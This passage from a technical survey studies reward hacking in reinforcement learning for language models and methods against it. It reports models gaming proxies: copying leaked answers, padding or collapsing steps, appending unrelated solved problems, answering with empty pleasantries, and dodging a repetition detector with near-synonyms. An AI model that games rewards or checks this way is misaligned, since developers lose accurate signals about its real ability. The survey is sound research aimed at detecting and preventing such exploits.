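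A fixed β can also be hard to tune. When Cohen and colleagues first tried one, the agent's reward far outweighed the penalty as soon as it found a good strategy, and a β high enough to prevent this stopped it from learning anything. They capped the agent's total divergence instead and gradually raised the cap.

They advise counting the total divergence over a whole episode instead of averaging it per token, the small piece of text a model writes at each step. Their longer conversations had less divergence per token under the same budget, but silence was at least as frequent. In *Steering RL Training*, the share of coding answers that overwrote tests rose from 0.09% to 93%. That change requires at least 6.3 nats of divergence per answer, but over a 500-token answer this is about 0.013 nats per token, which is easy to overlook.

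A penalty that is too strong slows learning and keeps the policy from learning behaviour that the reference policy lacks. In a small test by He and colleagues, a strong penalty prevented the reward from rising, while with a weak one the outputs collapsed into a few types. When training image generators, they therefore penalise only the most doubtful images, about 10% of each batch, which the proxy ranks much higher than two other reward models do. This method misses any exploit that also earns high scores from the other two models.

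Developers also replace the reference policy from time to time with a recent copy of the trained one. With an ordinary KL penalty, this removes much of the protection. Training to the optimum, resetting the reference to that policy and training to the new optimum gives the same result as halving β from the start. In the three-behaviour example, one reset raises exploitation from 47.7% to 87%.

Distance from the original model is also an imperfect sign of reward hacking. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, retrained a reward model to give low scores to the answers that optimisation against it selects, while still predicting the human preferences in its data. Picking the best of several summaries with the retrained model raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. Reinforcement learning on the new reward without a KL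 penalty then produced a policy that generally performed as well as or better than established methods, even though it was far from the original data and a strict KL penalty would have excluded it. Other methods, such as gradient regularization, replace the KL penalty with a constraint on the updates.

The occupancy and max-min methods both require choosing a setting, r, and a lower r means more caution. Liu and colleagues trained max-min policies at nine values of r, and the table shows the true reward at four of them.

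| Environment | Reference policy | r = 0.1 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −1,428 | −733 | −1,399 | −1,337 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −18.48 | −19.21 | −11.01 | −11.05 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −169.3 | −113.5 | −51.7 | −48.2 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 0.13 | 8.24 | 0.16 | 0.37 |

None of the nine values beat the reference policy in more than two of these four environments. Liu and colleagues suggest starting at a moderate r of about 0.3 to 0.4, but in the pandemic and glucose tasks those values would have done worse than no training. The most cautious setting did worse than the reference policy in all four environments. In theory, an extremely cautious setting should reproduce the reference policy, so these losses probably come from imperfect training.

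A better option is to estimate r. Developers can score a sample of the reference policy's outputs with a trusted check, calculate how those scores correlate with the proxy, and use the lower end of the correlation's confidence interval. With 100 outputs and a measured correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.63. But developers can learn little from such a sample about exploits that the reference policy rarely produces. If 0.09% of outputs contain an exploit, the chance that a sample of 100 includes at least one is about 9%.

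## Restricting which directions the weights may move

A KL penalty depends on how far a model's behaviour has moved, regardless of what the change achieves. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained one model on mathematics problems that leaked their answers and another on the same problems without the leak. The KL divergence rose in much the same way in both runs, even though the first model learned to copy the leaked answers while the second learned to solve the problems.

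Developers can instead restrict how training changes the weights. Trusted-direction gradient alignment, a method from 2026, allows only weight changes that resemble those from a short period of clean training. Gradient regularization allows changes in any direction but steers training away from weight values where a small change would sharply alter the reward.

### Singular directions of a weight change

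Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. Each matrix turns one list of numbers, the input to a layer, into another list, its output. If W₀ is a matrix before training and Wₜ is the same matrix after t updates, the weight change is ΔW = Wₜ − W₀. Singular value decomposition splits this change into simple parts, ordered from strongest to weakest:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ, called its singular value. The part shifts the layer's output along u by σ times the amount of v in the input. If σ₁ is 8 and σ₂ is 2, an input with equal amounts of v₁ and v₂ shifts the output four times as far along u₁ as along u₂. The first K parts together are the best rank-K approximation.

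A single direction in each weight matrix's change can account for nearly all of the improvement from reinforcement learning. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept only this leading direction, scaled it up to the size of the whole change and added it to the original model. On average, the resulting model had about 99% of the fully trained model's reasoning performance. The leading direction also moved along a nearly straight line during training, so the researchers could predict later checkpoints from early ones.

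Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, tested whether reward hacking disturbs this pattern. They compared the leading output direction at step 20 with the one at step 80, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In a clean run, the cosine averaged about 0.8 across layers for nearly every type of matrix. In a run where the model learned to hack, the average was roughly 0.2 lower, and the cosine fell below 0.1 in some individual layers. The gap was similar when they compared the five leading directions.

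Deng and colleagues conclude that hacking arises when updates drift away from the path of honest learning. Their measurement also fits a simpler explanation, that the rotation may result from a large change in the model's behaviour. In ordinary training on their task, the model learned the exploit within about 50 steps, so the two checkpoints come before and after that change. A run that exploited the loophole from its first step might keep a steady direction throughout.

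A similarity of 0.6 is also far above the 0.02 or so expected between two random directions in a space of 2,000 dimensions. Some of the overlap is automatic, because the change at step 80 includes the changes made before step 20. But the averages are not evidence that honest learning and hacking use entirely separate directions.

### Projecting gradients onto trusted directions

Trusted-direction gradient alignment has four steps, which developers apply to each weight matrix separately:

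1. Train the model for a small number of supervised steps on clean data, where it imitates good answers and has no reward to exploit.
2. Subtract the original weights from the new ones and take the singular value decomposition of the difference.
3. Keep the top K output directions, u₁ to u_K. Give each a weight αᵢ equal to its singular value divided by the sum of all K singular values.
4. During reinforcement learning, replace every gradient G with its weighted projection onto those directions.

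In symbols, the projected gradient is

G∥ = U Λ Uᵀ G,

where the columns of U are the K trusted directions and Λ is a diagonal matrix of the weights αᵢ. Multiplying by Uᵀ finds how much of the gradient lies along each trusted direction, Λ scales those amounts, and U turns them back into a change to the weight matrix. The method discards everything outside the trusted directions. With singular values of 8 and 2, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. With K = 1 the only weight is 1.

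The projection doesn't restrict the input directions, so the permitted region is larger than a small K suggests. Training can't add a new output direction to a layer, but it can change which inputs trigger the trusted ones. A model could therefore learn to respond to a leaked answer through an output direction it also uses for honest work.

The choice of warm-up rests on an untested assumption. Cai and colleagues found their simple structure only in reinforcement learning. When they trained models by supervised fine-tuning or by imitating a stronger model, no single direction recovered most of the gains. Deng and colleagues cite this work as a reason to trust leading directions, but they take their own directions from supervised steps.

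### The experiment with leaked answers

Deng and colleagues used a loophole that Wang and colleagues had designed. Each prompt gives the correct answer before the question, disguised as the problem's ID number, so a model can earn the full reward by copying that number. In the original tests, a Qwen2.5-3B model learned to copy it and then failed when the number was missing or wrong. The model's written reasoning often looked honest. In one counting problem, a mistake partway through happened to lead it to the leaked answer.

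The new experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 24,379 of these problems, sampling eight answers to each, and held out 1,498 for validation and evaluation. The proxy reward is accuracy with the leak present, and the true reward is accuracy with it absent. The methods compared included ordinary reinforcement learning, gradient regularization and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a related technique that also favours regions where small weight changes have little effect. All runs had a KL penalty with β = 0.001, far too weak to prevent copying.

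Under ordinary training, the proxy reward levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps. Gradient regularization and SAM delayed this only slightly. With trusted directions, the rank-5 and rank-10 runs reached that level at about step 200, and the rank-1 run did not reach it within 400 steps. The table gives the true reward. An epoch is one pass through the training problems.

| Method | Peak | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
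|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Trusted directions, rank 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Trusted directions, rank 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Trusted directions, rank 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

After two epochs, the three methods without trusted directions could no longer solve any problems without the leak, while the projected runs still solved more than half. The projected runs also reached peaks slightly above the 0.505 of ordinary training, which suggests that the projection didn't prevent a collapse merely by stopping the model from changing. The differences between ranks are too small to interpret, because a score near 0.5 has a sampling error of about 0.013 even with all 1,498 held-out problems.

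The two-epoch figures look less reassuring when compared with the proxy curves. Each update used 256 problems with eight sampled answers each, so an epoch took about 95 steps and two epochs about 190. The rank-5 and rank-10 scores in the table's last column therefore come from roughly ten steps before those runs began to exploit the leak. At these ranks the method delayed exploitation, and a developer who stopped at two epochs would have seen no sign of it. The rank-1 run is better evidence because it lasted about four epochs without reaching the hacking level, although it too may have ended before the exploit appeared.

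Deng and colleagues call the study preliminary. It covers one small model with a single planted loophole, so there was little opportunity for displacement. They also did not examine whether the later exploitation at ranks 5 and 10 was subtler than the early exploitation under ordinary training. A model that copies the answer at step 250 may hide it better or worse than one that copies it at step 50, and the reward curves would not show the difference.

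### Why projection delays an exploit

The projection changes the update but not the reward. Copying still earns as much reward as solving the task, so the incentive to copy remains, but the projection changes how fast the model can learn to do it.

Let G be the gradient of the proxy reward, gᵢ the size of its component along trusted direction uᵢ, and g_out the size of everything outside the trusted directions. A small ordinary step with learning rate η raises the proxy by about

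η(g₁² + … + g_K² + g_out²),

while a projected step raises it by about

η(α₁g₁² + … + α_K g_K²).

Every term in the second expression is a square times a positive weight, so to first order a projected step raises the proxy reward unless the gradient has no component along any trusted direction, in which case the reward doesn't change.

Suppose two trusted directions have weights 0.8 and 0.2, and an exploit produces a gradient with components of 0.1 and 1.0 along them and 2.0 outside them. An ordinary step raises the proxy by (0.01 + 1 + 4)η = 5.01η. A projected step raises it by (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 1)η = 0.208η, about 1/24 as much.

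The table adds two more cases. In each row, the whole gradient comes from one behaviour, and the last three columns show the gain in proxy reward as a multiple of η.

| Behaviour | Along u₁ | Along u₂ | Outside | Ordinary step | Rank 2 | Rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit unlike clean training | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.01 | 0.208 | 0.01 |
| Honest work | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.05 | 0.802 | 1.00 |
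| Exploit similar to clean training | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.666 | 0.81 |

The first exploit grows about 500 times more slowly at rank 1, which would explain why the rank-1 run went longest without the exploit. Honest work barely slows down as long as it mostly uses the leading clean direction, but a skill that needed new output directions would slow down as much as the exploit.

The third row shows how the projection could cause displacement. In ordinary training, the first exploit raises the proxy more than four times as fast as the third-row exploit. With two trusted directions, the third-row exploit, which resembles clean training, raises it about three times as fast as the first. The method offers little protection against an exploit whose weight changes resemble those of honest work, even if the exploit looks dishonest to a reader. No experiment has tested this prediction.

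The factor of 24 assumes plain gradient steps. Most language-model training uses Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's update by a running estimate of that weight's usual gradient size. This division cancels changes in a gradient's overall scale, as Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. If the optimiser restored every step in the example to the same length, the exploit would grow only about 2.3 times more slowly than in ordinary training. Because Adam rescales each weight separately, it can also tilt an update out of the trusted directions. Developers who want the restriction to hold exactly have to project the final update as well as the gradient.

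Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analysed how the overlap between honest work and hacking affects ordinary training. They divide answers into correct ones (G), hacks that the reward check accepts (H) and rejected ones (N). For each group, let s be the direction of weight change that raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest, and let q be the share of hacks among accepted answers. That share grows exactly when

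(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q|s_H − s_G|² > 0.

The first term is positive if the direction that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. The second term is never negative, and for given directions it increases with the share of hacks. In a small simulation, Moya and colleagues fixed the starting rates of correct and hacked answers and varied only the first term. When this term started positive, correctness soon fell. When it started slightly negative, correctness rose and later fell, and when it started strongly negative, correctness rose throughout the plotted period. The starting rate of an exploit is therefore not enough to predict whether it will spread.

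### Penalising steep gradients

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, limit sharpness instead of direction. A maximum of the proxy reward is sharp if small changes to the weights lower the reward a great deal, and flat if they hardly matter. Training maximises

E[R] − γ‖∇J‖²,

where J is the average proxy reward E[R], ∇J is its gradient with respect to the weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty.

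The argument for this penalty is that the proxy should be more accurate around a flat maximum than a sharp one. Sharp maxima tend to involve pairs of nearly identical answers that have about the same true quality but very different proxy scores, so the proxy must be wrong about at least one answer in each pair. The proof covers policies that choose from a continuous range of actions with Gaussian noise. Language models choose discrete tokens, and the support for them is experimental.

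The method computes the gradient, takes a tiny trial step along it, computes the gradient again, and uses the difference between the two gradients to move the weights towards flatter regions. In one mathematics experiment, this raised the time for a weight update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

Ackermann and colleagues compared the method to a KL penalty on Qwen2.5 models of several sizes. For instruction following, the table gives the percentage of answers that a GPT-4.1-nano judge preferred to reference answers. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it gives test accuracy after training with rewards from either a rule that checks the answer or a small language model judge.

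| Task | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.5B | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Instruction following | 1.5B | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Instruction following | 3B | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K, rule | 0.5B | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| GSM8K, rule | 1.5B | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| GSM8K, model judge | 0.5B | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| GSM8K, model judge | 1.5B | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

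Gradient regularization did best in every row, with the largest gains where a model acted as judge. Without a penalty, the 0.5B model learned to add extra brackets and made-up HTML tags that confused the judge, and the gradient norm rose as the hacking began. The researchers tuned the strength of both penalties for the instruction-following task but not for mathematics, so gradient regularization's margins over the KL penalty in mathematics are less certain.

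Ackermann and colleagues also found that resetting the reference policy of a KL penalty improved results unexpectedly, since in theory a reset only weakens the penalty. In a summarisation task, resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed penalty strength did as well. The gradient norm fell during each stage between resets, and they think this kept training where the reward model was accurate.

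Gradient regularization may favour a maximum that is flat but wrong, as its developers acknowledge. The leaked answers probably create such a maximum, because copying a number that is always correct is a dependable strategy that small weight changes need not disrupt. Exploiting a judge that falls for odd formatting is less dependable, since it may fail when the formatting changes slightly. This difference would explain why gradient regularization worked against a confused judge but only postponed the collapse in the experiment by Deng and colleagues. In a case like theirs, a low gradient norm would not rule out reward hacking.

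### Restrictions that use evidence of correctness

Moya and colleagues prove that neither a KL penalty nor gradient regularization can guarantee fewer hacks without also risking correct answers. Two tasks can have the same reward check even though the accepted answers that are correct in one are hacks in the other. Both penalties depend only on the policy and the reward, so training runs identically on the two tasks, and any update that reduces hacks in the first reduces correct answers in the second. The penalties may still help on a particular task, as the results above show, but that doesn't establish that they will help on another. The argument only partly applies to trusted directions because the clean warm-up adds information about correctness, although Deng and colleagues prove no guarantee for them.

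Moya and colleagues instead use audits, which reveal whether an accepted answer is correct, to change the update. They estimate from the audited hacks which weight change would make hacks more common, remove the part along the reward gradient, and subtract the rest from the update. In theory, this correction does not change how fast the acceptance rate grows at that moment, so any reduction in hacks is matched by an equal increase in correct answers.

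They tested this on a 0.5-billion-parameter model that had to replace a string of digits according to a rule, with a reward check that covered only the last two digits of the result. Ordinary GRPO reached 99.4% acceptance while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. With the correction, correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. The labels took no effort to obtain in this toy task, but on real programming work each audit might need an expert.

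Ward and colleagues restrict which weights an update can change, rather than the direction of the update. They add two sets of new weights to a model and use a monitor to flag suspected hacks. Flagged answers update only the second set, which the developers delete after training. On an arithmetic task that allowed three kinds of exploit, their monitor recognised just one. Once the second set was deleted, the 8-billion-parameter model almost never used any of the three. On a version of the task without loopholes, its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

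In that experiment the two unrecognised exploits never became common even before the deletion, probably because the recognised one already earned the full reward. Six toy environments provided a harder test, because in some of them a much smaller model used unrecognised exploits throughout training. Deleting the second set reduced hacking there more than any other method. But deletion can fail if what those weights learn from flagged hacks does not carry over to unflagged ones, and it can also remove useful skills stored in the same weights.

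## Rewarding each step of the reasoning

Trusted directions and gradient regularization change how a model learns from a reward. A process reward model changes the reward itself by scoring each step of a model's reasoning, so that a lucky or copied answer should earn less than a well-reasoned one. The scores come from another trained network, and a policy can exploit that network's mistakes as well as the rule developers use to combine the scores into a reward.

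### How a process reward model learns to score steps

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, built the most widely used dataset for this purpose. People marked each step in solutions to mathematics problems as positive, neutral or negative. A positive step is correct and moves the solution forward. A neutral step is correct and easy to check but makes no progress, and a negative step is wrong or unreasonable. The labellers usually stopped at the first negative step. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. A language model trained on these labels predicts, at the end of each step in a new solution, the probability that the step is correct.

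Lightman and colleagues got their best results by counting neutral steps as positive, so a step that achieves nothing can score as well as one that solves the problem. Neutral steps had already caused trouble in an early phase of labelling. People labelled several alternatives for each step, and the solution continued from a randomly chosen positive one, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made little progress.

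Some process reward models estimate how promising a step is rather than whether it is correct. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these two kinds of label. The step "Let x be the number of apples", for example, is certainly correct, but it is weak evidence that the solution will succeed.

Researchers first expected step scores to be safer than outcome scores because step scores reward reasoning that people have approved. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) checked solutions that reached the right answer for reasoning errors. They found errors in 12.4% of these solutions from a model trained only on final answers and 3.8% from one trained on step scores, though the second model had also learned from human-written solutions. In a problem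 about face masks, one outcome-trained model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still got the right answer. Uesato and colleagues also argued that scoring actions one at a time removes the incentive to tamper with later feedback. Rewards for foresight take this idea further. Lightman and colleagues called step scores "inherently safer", but used them only to pick the best of up to 1,860 finished solutions to each problem, without training a model to maximise them.

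### How the combining rule shapes the exploit

Lightman and colleagues ranked finished solutions by multiplying together the probabilities that each step was correct. The solutions chosen this way were correct 78.2% of the time, compared with 77.6% when they used the lowest step score instead. The choice of rule hardly matters when the solutions are already written, but it can matter more in training, because a policy can change what it writes to suit the rule.

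Suppose a process reward model gives 0.9 to each step of a sound five-step solution, because each step makes a claim that might be wrong. It gives 0.95 to trivial steps, such as restating the question. The table compares several answers under four rules.

| Answer | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five sound steps | 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Ten trivial steps | 9.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
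| Five sound steps and ten trivial ones | 14.0 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| One trivial step | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Four sound steps and a wrong one (0.2) | 3.8 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| The same with ten trivial steps added | 13.3 | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Ten trivial steps score higher than the sound solution under every rule, although they solve nothing. With a sum, every extra step raises the score. With a mean, length alone doesn't help, but padding dilutes a mistake and lifts the flawed solution from 0.76 to 0.89. With a minimum, padding is useless and a single error lowers the score sharply, so the easiest way to score high is to claim nothing that could be wrong. A product has the same effect and also penalises length.

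### Sums reward planning and repetition

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reported that a policy trained with step rewards could earn excessive reward by repeating unnecessary steps. Web agents can exploit summed rewards in a similar way. In an example from *What Broke & Why* (2026), an agent rewarded for each step keeps filling in form fields and never submits the form.

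Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, explain how this happens inside an update. Standard reinforcement learning credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. A step becomes more likely if its credit is positive and less likely if it is negative. Their process reward model gives negative scores to steps it classifies as wrong. The table shows an answer from their training, with three planning steps followed by a six-step attempt at the solution that contains errors.

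| Step | Score | Credit from a sum | Credit from a softened minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

The sum reinforces all three planning steps and discourages every solving step, including the two that scored well. A policy trained this way learns to plan without solving. In one example, the policy listed seven steps for simplifying a trigonometric expression and named the identities to use in each, but never did the calculation. A reader skimming the answer could easily mistake it for a solution.

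Two fixes keep the sum but remove the benefit of length. The 2024 paper rewards each step with the difference between adjacent scores. When these differences are added up, the scores in the middle cancel, so extra steps no longer raise the total. *ProRL* (2026), which concerns recommendation systems, subtracts the average step score from every step's score, so an average step adds nothing. In the example with five sound steps and ten trivial ones, the average is 0.933. The ten trivial steps then earn 0.17 in total and the five sound ones lose 0.17, so the method still favors trivial steps over sound ones.

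### Averages change how a policy divides its work

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model against a process reward model that writes a justification before judging each step and ends with a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution. One of their reward formulas was

reward = 0.4 × (steps marked correct / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict,

where the verdict is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Under this formula the policy inflated its step count. It solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps early in training (step 80) and in 39 steps later (step 270), by breaking simple conversions into several lines. Both versions reached the correct answer, so a check of final answers would not have revealed the change.

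Adding steps raises the reward by diluting errors. A wrong solution with 3 bad steps out of 19 earns 0.4 × 16/19, or 0.34. If the policy spreads the same work over 39 steps and still makes 3 bad ones, it earns 0.37. This small difference can have a large effect when the other answers earn similar rewards, because GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This formula gave the lowest test accuracy of the four that Rahman and colleagues compared.

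Another formula, taken from earlier work, produced the opposite exploit. It divides each step's reward by the number of steps in the solution, then compares the result with the average over all steps in the group. Suppose one correct solution has ten steps and another has only one. Each of the ten steps earns 0.1 and the single step earns 1. The average over the eleven steps is about 0.18, so the ten steps count as below average and the single step as far above it. Without a penalty on the number of steps, the policy learned to put whole solutions inside a single step marker.

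Cheng and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they compared each answer with an average per step. Their software split answers into steps at blank lines, and the policy stopped writing blank lines. The reward model then scored each answer as one very long step.

### Appended solutions

A policy can also exploit a process reward model's overall verdict. When Rahman and colleagues rewarded only the verdict and set no rules on format, the policy attempted the assigned problem and then added an unrelated problem that it could solve. In one case, the assigned question was how long a walk takes, including a coffee stop, and the correct answer was 204 minutes. The policy answered 2.5, then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2 as the unrelated problem, and received the full reward.

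With both process reward models, the training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps, while accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero. With a third reward model, which scored only whether the answer was correct, training seemed to work until about step 400 and then collapsed in the same way. A 300-step trial would have made the third model look better, although it had the same weakness.

### High step scores with almost no correct answers

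In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two openly available process reward models by training the same policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, against each. The problems came from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for school students. The researchers trained with GRPO, using only the step scores as the reward, and tracked accuracy separately.

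| | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| What a step score estimates | Chance that the solution will succeed | Whether the step is correct |
| Rule for the whole answer | Score of the last step | Lowest step score |
| Reward during training | From about 0.1 to above 0.8 | 1.0 within 100 steps |
| Accuracy | Near zero, with a peak of 3–4% | Fell to 0% |
| What the policy learned to write | Elaborate but flawed reasoning | One empty sentence |

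With the Qwen reward model, the policy ended up answering every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no mistake, so its lowest step score is as high as possible. Cheng and colleagues found the same weakness in a different reward model. After long training with a minimum rule, their policy answered with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. A pleasantry is harmless as the opening of a longer answer, and they explain that such a reward model scores each step from the text so far, without information about whether more will follow.

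In the Skywork run, the policy wrote long, fluent mathematics that was almost always wrong. This is more worrying than an empty answer for anyone who inspects outputs by eye, because an empty answer is easy to notice.

### The rephrasing test

Tiwari and colleagues tested how much of the Skywork policy's higher reward came from its style. They took the policy's answers to 2025 AIME problems, which it had not trained on, and had them reworded without changing the mathematics. If the reward reflected the reasoning, the rewording should have changed it little.

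Training raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rewording lowered the score to 0.472, which removed 0.169, or 43%, of that gain.

The other 57% of the gain survived rewording, but it is not evidence of better reasoning, because accuracy on the training problems never exceeded 4%. Rewording mostly preserves an answer's plan and level of detail, which the reward model may also have overvalued. Wording accounted for 43% of the gain, but the undeserved share is probably much larger.

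Rewording might lower scores even if the policy had not learned to exploit style. Tiwari and colleagues didn't reword the untrained policy's answers as a comparison, but they had tested a larger Skywork reward model on ordinary solutions, where rephrasing lowered the score by only 0.02 on average. If the smaller model behaves similarly, most of the drop comes from what the policy learned. This also shows a limit of testing reward models in advance, because style barely seemed to affect scores on ordinary solutions and had a large effect only on answers that training had optimised against a model of the same family.

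The choice of policy and problems made correct solutions rare. A year's two AIME papers contain 30 problems, so an accuracy of 3–4% means about one correct answer. GRPO cannot reinforce correct solutions that the policy almost never writes, so exploits were nearly the only way to raise the reward. The experiment shows that a policy can push these step scores close to their maximum while solving almost none of the problems, but it doesn't measure how often a policy that can solve its problems would stop solving them.

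Cheng and colleagues provide some evidence on that question. They trained more capable models on roughly 8,000 problems of moderate to high difficulty, and accuracy improved substantially before the exploits became dominant.

### Giving credit according to the worst step

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with minimum-form credit. Let w be the step with the lowest score. Every step up to and including w receives that lowest score as its credit, and later steps receive nothing. In practice they use a smooth version, which multiplies each score rᵢ by the weight

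exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

and then adds up the results as usual. With their setting of T = 0.1, a step that scores 0.23 lower than another gets about ten times its weight, so the worst steps dominate. The last column of the nine-step table uses a much gentler setting, T = 1, and even there every step of the faulty answer loses probability, with the largest loss at the first mistake.

Minimum-form credit delayed the exploitation and changed its form. With summed credit, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the policy's average score on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. With minimum-form credit, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and matched the accuracy of training with a final-answer reward in about 30% as many steps. But at step 270 the verifiable accuracy fell sharply while the step reward kept rising. Cheng and colleagues observed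 such hacking in every run that relied on step scores alone, and it usually ended in empty answers.

The reported benchmark results come from the best checkpoint of each run. A developer can get the same benefit only by measuring true accuracy often enough to know when to stop, which requires a set of problems with known answers.

*PRPO* (2026) points out that minimum-form credit discards most of the reward model's information about steps other than the lowest-scoring one, especially the good steps.

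### Adding final-answer rewards

Developers who know the correct answers to some problems can reward those answers directly. Cheng and colleagues did this for 800 of their 8,000 problems and kept the step scores for all 8,000. With minimum-form credit, this run was about as stable as one that used only final answers. The table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks.

| Base model | Before training | Final answers only | Step scores and 10% final answers |
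|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The combination did best for all three models, though most of the five-point gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes from one small benchmark, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. Training with summed credit still collapsed at step 25, even with the final-answer rewards.

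Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with minimum-form credit and final-answer rewards but doubled the weight of the step scores. For the first 360 steps, the only highly repetitive answers were incorrect, and they did no harm. At step 361, some long, repetitive answers passed the final-answer check and earned its reward. Training collapsed within five updates, by step 365. Reward and accuracy both fell, so this was not a stable exploit like the empty answers, but the collapse began with behaviour that the reward check had wrongly encouraged.

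The researchers then withheld the final-answer reward from repetitive answers, which they detected by looking for repeated stretches of text. The policy switched to repeating itself in near-synonyms, which the detector missed, and training still collapsed. This is a clear case of displacement, and the new exploit was harder to detect.

Final-answer rewards are also of little use when the policy almost never succeeds. *What Broke & Why* describes this problem for web agents. If an agent earns credit for good steps only when it completes the task, it can't collect rewards by filling in fields forever. But early in training every attempt fails, so every reward is zero and the agent has nothing to learn from. The suggested compromise is to keep some rewards for checked progress and, once the agent sometimes succeeds, make others depend on success.

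*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach to one mathematics problem. The correct answer, 117, earns the full reward regardless of the step scores, and a common near miss, 118, earns 0.6. Other answers earn their step score, minus 0.3 if the reasoning goes round in circles. This requires someone to know the likely mistakes in advance. A policy that never reaches 117 or 118 still gets its only reward from the step scores, and a model still has to detect the circular reasoning.

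### Format rules and step penalties

Rahman and colleagues stopped the appended solutions with a format rule. A response earned nothing unless it had exactly one answer section and exactly one boxed result, with no text after the answer. Under this rule, their best process reward model raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 34.5% to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for training on known answers. The reward was that model's final verdict, without separate credit for each step. Rewards assigned at random produced no improvement, so the gain did not come from training alone.

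This is the strongest result for process reward models among these experiments, and it required no known answers during reinforcement learning. The rule removes one exploit completely because a program can check it exactly. It does not catch wrong solutions that are in the right format and that the reward model scores highly. The same reward model scored 65.7 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution, so it makes many mistakes that a policy could learn to exploit.

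The evidence for step penalties is weaker. In runs without a penalty on the number of steps, Rahman and colleagues observed that the number grew without limit under one formula and collapsed to one under another. A penalty can discourage either extreme, but the policy still determines where one step ends and the next begins. It can put more into each step to stay under a maximum, or split steps that belong together to reach a minimum.

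Limits on length can have a similar side effect. *ExpRL* (2026) trained a model with process rewards and a limit on answer length, and many of its answers ended up with one step marker or none. A related model trained without the limit kept a wide range of step counts. Developers who add such a limit need to check that the reward model still scores separate steps.

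## Rewarding foresight instead of later results

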